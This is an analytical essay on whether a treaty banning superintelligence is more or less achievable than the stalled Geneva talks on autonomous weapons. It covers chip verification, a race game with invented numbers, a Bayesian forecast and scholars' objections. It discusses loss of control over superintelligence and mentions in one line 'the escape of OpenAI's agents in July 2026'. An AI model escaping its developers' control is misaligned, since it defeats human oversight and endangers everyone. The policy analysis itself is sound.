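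The US government can quickly halt a leading AI developer without waiting for a treaty, but halting only one achieves little. In June 2026, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, according to Amir's article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Anthropic could comply only by disabling them for every customer. The company said that people could already reproduce the vulnerability behind the order in rival systems.

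Private ownership can also make AI harder to restrict. Governments funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas companies will probably keep advancing AI whatever governments do, according to a study in BlueDot Impact's compilation. AI companies have investors and customers to satisfy, and they can lobby against a law or challenge it in court. The Pentagon faced no such opposition from a private owner in 1995, when it could stop the Army's rifle-mounted laser program with an order.

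A few companies are probably easier to restrain than dozens of armies. This advantage shrinks if a government sees its companies' models as a source of national power, as President Trump does, because it would then feel that restraining them meant disarming itself.

### Software and chips

Inspectors would struggle to enforce a ban on autonomous weapons because a drone that picks its own targets can look exactly like one flown by a person. Training a frontier AI model leaves more evidence. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) calls hardware "uniquely governable" among the inputs to AI, because chips are physical objects with a known speed.

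The hardware for an autonomous weapon can be far cheaper than the hardware an AI treaty would cover. MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring of any group of chips worth more than about $500,000 at 2025 prices. The same money would buy 1,000 drone computers at $500 each, similar to those investigators found in the wreckage of Russian drones. Each is an ordinary civilian product that might or might not end up choosing a target.

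AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) questions whether chips are scarce enough for this purpose. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China despite American export controls. The controls may also become less effective as Chinese companies learn to make their own chips and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

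Open models are a further problem. Every nuclear bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, but a developer has to train a model only once. After that, anyone who obtains the file can copy it at almost no cost, though running it still takes some chips. Inspectors therefore have to catch a forbidden training run before it ends. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work by some researchers who make this point about released models and add that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

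Another researcher in that review, Baker, concludes from the history of nuclear inspections that the difficulties of verification may be manageable if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early. That seems right for the largest training runs, at least for the next few years. Easier verification is the clearest advantage an AI ban has over a weapons ban, but also the advantage most likely to disappear.

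### What the law already covers

The laws of war apply to autonomous weapons even if states never agree on a treaty about them. An army that used one to attack civilians today would be breaking the law. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen, argues in an article for the Hoover Institution that military lawyers are a form of human control, because they assess whether a new weapon can comply with these laws.

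Existing law gives diplomats principles and precedents to work from. New bans often grow out of old ones, and Scharre and Lamberth trace the modern treaties on chemical and biological weapons back to ancient rules against poison. Existing law also gives opponents of a ban an argument, which Russia used in Geneva, that new rules are unnecessary because the law already covers autonomous weapons.

No comparable body of international law covers the development of AI. AI Frontiers argues that existing institutions and national policies govern almost every area in which people might use AI, from bank loans to weapons testing. But a superintelligence might do damage while a company was still training or testing it, before anyone put it to a use that those institutions and policies cover. The European Union's AI Act is a partial exception, but it applies only to the EU market and draws more on product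 safety law than on arms control.

Supporters of an international AI ban would therefore have to create most of its definitions and institutions from scratch. They have more to build on in national regulation. Nuclear regulators require operators to show that certain risks stay below preset limits, and some of the researchers Hatz reviews want the same rule for AI developers. A conditional ban could use that rule if someone found a way to measure the risks.

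### Whether later law could repair the harm

Governments have often corrected a weak law after a disaster. Armies used poison gas in the First World War despite the rules of 1899. In 1925 states banned its use but still allowed armies to make and store it. They banned possession and gave inspectors intrusive powers only in 1993, as Trabucco recounts. Correcting the law took most of a century, and many people died in the meantime, but it was still possible. If drones kill civilians unlawfully, investigators can likewise gather evidence, courts can punish those responsible and states can tighten the rules.

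Loss of control over a superintelligence might leave no one able to respond afterward, which is the main reason for acting before there is proof. But the lack of proof also makes a ban harder to win. When governments first discussed controlling nuclear technology, people had seen what it did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to one study in BlueDot Impact's compilation, future technologies may not produce such "visceral harms" before governments try to control them. There have been AI accidents, including the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but none has frightened the world as Hiroshima did.

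Even after Hiroshima, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to have an international body control nuclear materials and all dangerous nuclear work. Boudreaux, one of the researchers Hatz discusses, thinks Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. China might see a halt in AI development the same way if it came while American companies were ahead. Supporters of a ban would then have to offer China something in return, even after a frightening accident.

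### The value of being nearly there

An army gains from an autonomous weapon that works, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think no state should want a superintelligence, because nobody gains from an AI that nobody controls. Aguirre argues similarly in a later essay, *Control Inversion*, that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it".

A government might still gain a great deal by getting close. AI Frontiers contrasts nuclear weapons, where even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, with AI, where each improvement is worth something. More nuclear weapons add little once a country has enough to strike back after any attack, and nobody can yet see a similar plateau for AI.

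An example with invented numbers shows how this could draw two countries into a disaster neither wants. Each decides whether to train a stronger system. If only one does, it gains a lead worth 10 and its rival loses 10. If both do, neither gains a lead. Each new system has a 4 per cent chance of escaping control, in which case each country would lose 100 and any lead would be worthless.

A country that trains alone can expect to gain 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 100, or 5.6. If both train, the chance that at least one system escapes is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8 per cent, so each can expect to lose 7.8. The table gives the first country's expected result.

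| | Rival stops | Rival trains |
|---|---|---|
| First country stops | 0 | −13.6 |
| First country trains | 5.6 | −7.8 |

Training is the better choice for each country whatever its rival does, so both train, and both do worse than if both had stopped. If they repeat this ten times, the chance that a system escapes reaches 56 per cent.

A treaty would help here, as long as each country could check on the other. If the chance of escape were above 10 per cent, stopping would be better for each country whatever its rival did, and they would hardly need a treaty. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this situation just before superintelligence. But leaders may not know how close they are, and may think each step is as safe as the last.

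Experts disagree about how dangerous the AI race is and how much a lead is worth. Three of them contributed to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Miles Brundage warns that companies are cutting corners as they race, which suggests a higher chance of disaster. James Fearon argues that nuclear powers will remain vulnerable to each other's weapons even with AGI. If so, a lead may be worth less than governments suppose. With a lead worth 3 instead of 10, both countries in the example would do better to stop. Sarah Kreps sees most of the danger in the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge one another. If she is right, a pause could prolong that period.

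Autonomous weapons, like superintelligence, pose some danger to all sides, since they might start a war by accident, but an army can use them for years without that happening. A rival therefore has a better reason to accept a ban on superintelligence than a ban on a useful drone. That reason only persuades leaders who believe the next step in AI development is dangerous, so those who expect to stop just in time will keep going.

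### Who has to join

A weapons treaty can do some good without the great powers, as the mine ban treaty did, partly by making a weapon shameful even for countries that never sign. Scharre and Lamberth think the drafters of the landmine and cluster munitions treaties understood this. They wrote a simple promise never to use the weapons, which was good for creating a stigma, and put the complicated exceptions in the definitions.

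A ban on superintelligence could not partly succeed in the way a ban on autonomous weapons could. If nine of the ten leading developers stopped and the tenth carried on, the world would still get superintelligence, though perhaps later. Stigma might make it harder for the tenth to hire researchers or raise money, but it would probably not deter a government that expected to gain a decisive advantage.

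A ban on advanced AI would have to achieve much more than the nuclear non-proliferation treaty has. In 1960 John F. Kennedy feared that 10, 15 or 20 nations might have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. According to BlueDot Impact, nine had nuclear weapons in 2023, including three that acquired them after the treaty took effect in 1970. That is a considerable success by Kennedy's standard, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, a ban on it would fail if even one developer built it.

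However, fewer governments would have to agree to a treaty on superintelligence. Scharre and Lamberth find that arms control is easier when few countries need to take part, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on several complicated treaties despite their hostility. A superintelligence treaty could begin with the United States, China and the main chip-making countries. The landmine campaign went ahead without the United States and China, but this treaty would need both.

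Governments might instead try to stop an outsider with threats. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues for "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to attack the infrastructure it depends on. Nobody would have to sign a treaty, but each side would have to detect the other's project in time and stop at sabotage without starting a war.

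### Scholars who reject the arms control model

Some scholars think these differences make arms control the wrong model for AI. An AI Frontiers article describes the nuclear regime as a cartel that controls exports of nuclear material. A cartel works only if its members control something that others can't get without them, and AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. The article recommends models such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for technologies that are already widely available.

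Those bodies are a sensible model for most uses of AI. But aviation has become safer partly because people investigated crashes and learned from them, so the model is less suitable for a technology whose first failure might be final. AI Frontiers accepts that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make it more like the atomic bomb, but calls the concept "ambiguous and unproven". Its criticism is therefore stronger against nuclear-style controls on AI in general than against a ban limited to superintelligence.

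Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* is about terrorists and others who might use AI to attack computer networks or make biological weapons. She would prefer that governments and companies prepare defences during "adaptation buffers", the time between a dangerous ability first appearing in a leading model and its spread to everyone else. She considers this more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the spread. The approach makes good sense against misuse, but it offers less protection against loss of control, which could happen at the leading developer before the ability had spread.

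Trabucco doubts that a ban would work for military AI, which she calls "too diffuse to ban outright, too consequential to ignore". She observes that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. Still, she wants lawmakers to act before a catastrophe, and suggests looking for a middle ground in regulation.

Hatz defends the nuclear comparison after reviewing 43 studies that use it. Contrary to what many critics assume, Hatz argues, the comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are not alike, because it can supply concepts such as deterrence, make bold proposals easier to discuss and show which past failures to avoid, such as the Baruch Plan. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it also makes the comparison hard to fault. If scholars can learn from the comparison whether or not the cases match, a government cannot use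 it alone to decide which policy to adopt.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) relies mainly on nuclear precedents, though it admits that no historical analogy fits AI perfectly. One reason it gives for using them is that AI researchers already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence. Those intuitions make the comparison easier to explain, but they aren't evidence that it is accurate.

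Scharre and Lamberth think the closest precedent is the effort to control industrial weapons around 1900. The leading military powers met to discuss arms control in 17 years between 1874 and 1938. Many of the meetings produced no agreement, and some agreements failed in wartime. If AI follows that pattern, governments should expect decades of diplomacy with modest results, which would be little help if superintelligence arrives soon.

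### The dry run after Geneva

Aguirre argued in 2020 that controlling autonomous weapons would be a dry run for governing AGI. Six years later, states agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument. Max Tegmark complained to the Associated Press that states had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year".

On one reading, this is a bad sign for efforts to ban or pause advanced AI. The weapons campaign had existing law to build on, a standing forum, the support of 98 states for a binding instrument, and a widespread feeling that machines should not decide to kill. A campaign against superintelligence has less of each. Arms control successes also tend to build on earlier ones, as the 2008 ban on cluster munitions built on the 1997 ban on landmines. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have produced no success for AI negotiators to build on.

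The other reading is that weapons were the harder problem. Brundage and colleagues list four conditions that favour arms control:

- There is a clear line between what is banned and what is allowed.
- The weapon seems more horrible than it is useful.
- States can tell whether others are complying.
- Few states need to take part.

A ban on superintelligence probably does worse than a weapons ban on the first condition. How it does on the second depends on whether leaders believe the warnings. It does better on the last two, because inspectors can count chips and only a few countries have leading developers. In Geneva, by contrast, any of 128 countries could veto an agreement on a technology that had already proved useful in Ukraine. Russia did much to weaken the final text there, but a treaty on superintelligence could probably begin without Russia, since most of the leading developers are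 elsewhere.

A reader who replied to Aguirre in 2020 foresaw part of this, writing that agreement on AI weapons looked relatively easy at the time but that this would change "in proportion to their battlefield utility". Aguirre may have been right that weapons were the easiest opportunity in 2020 but wrong about 2026. The reader also disputed the purpose of the exercise, writing in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* that "We don't want to lay the groundwork for a ban on AGI". The reader wanted practice in developing AI responsibly, which a weapons ban might prevent.

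Many campaigners blame the forum for the outcome in Geneva. Løvold quotes the political theorist Elke Schwarz, who said the outcome "calls into question the viability of the current negotiating framework". The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) states, "We must take the issue elsewhere." If the forum was the main obstacle, the outcome is weaker evidence about AI, because the United States and China could negotiate without 126 other governments. But taking the weapons talks elsewhere means proceeding without the governments that object, and that would not work for superintelligence if the United States were one of them.

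How much the failure of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons should lower a forecast of an effective ban on superintelligence depends on which is harder to ban. Suppose someone had put the chance of a superintelligence ban at 20 per cent, and thought the talks would fail 95 per cent of the time in a world unable to achieve one. If weapons are harder to ban, the talks would often fail even in a world that could ban superintelligence, perhaps 80 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the forecast then falls only to 17 per cent. If weapons are easier to ban, a world able to ban superintelligence should usually have managed a weapons treaty too. With a 40 per cent chance of the talks failing in such a world, the forecast falls to about 10 per cent.

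Russia's part in the failure to ban autonomous weapons is a reason to lower our estimate of the chances of a ban on superintelligence by a smaller amount, but the American part is a reason to lower it further. No ban on superintelligence can work without the United States, and the administration that resisted binding rules on weapons in Geneva has also rejected international control of AI.
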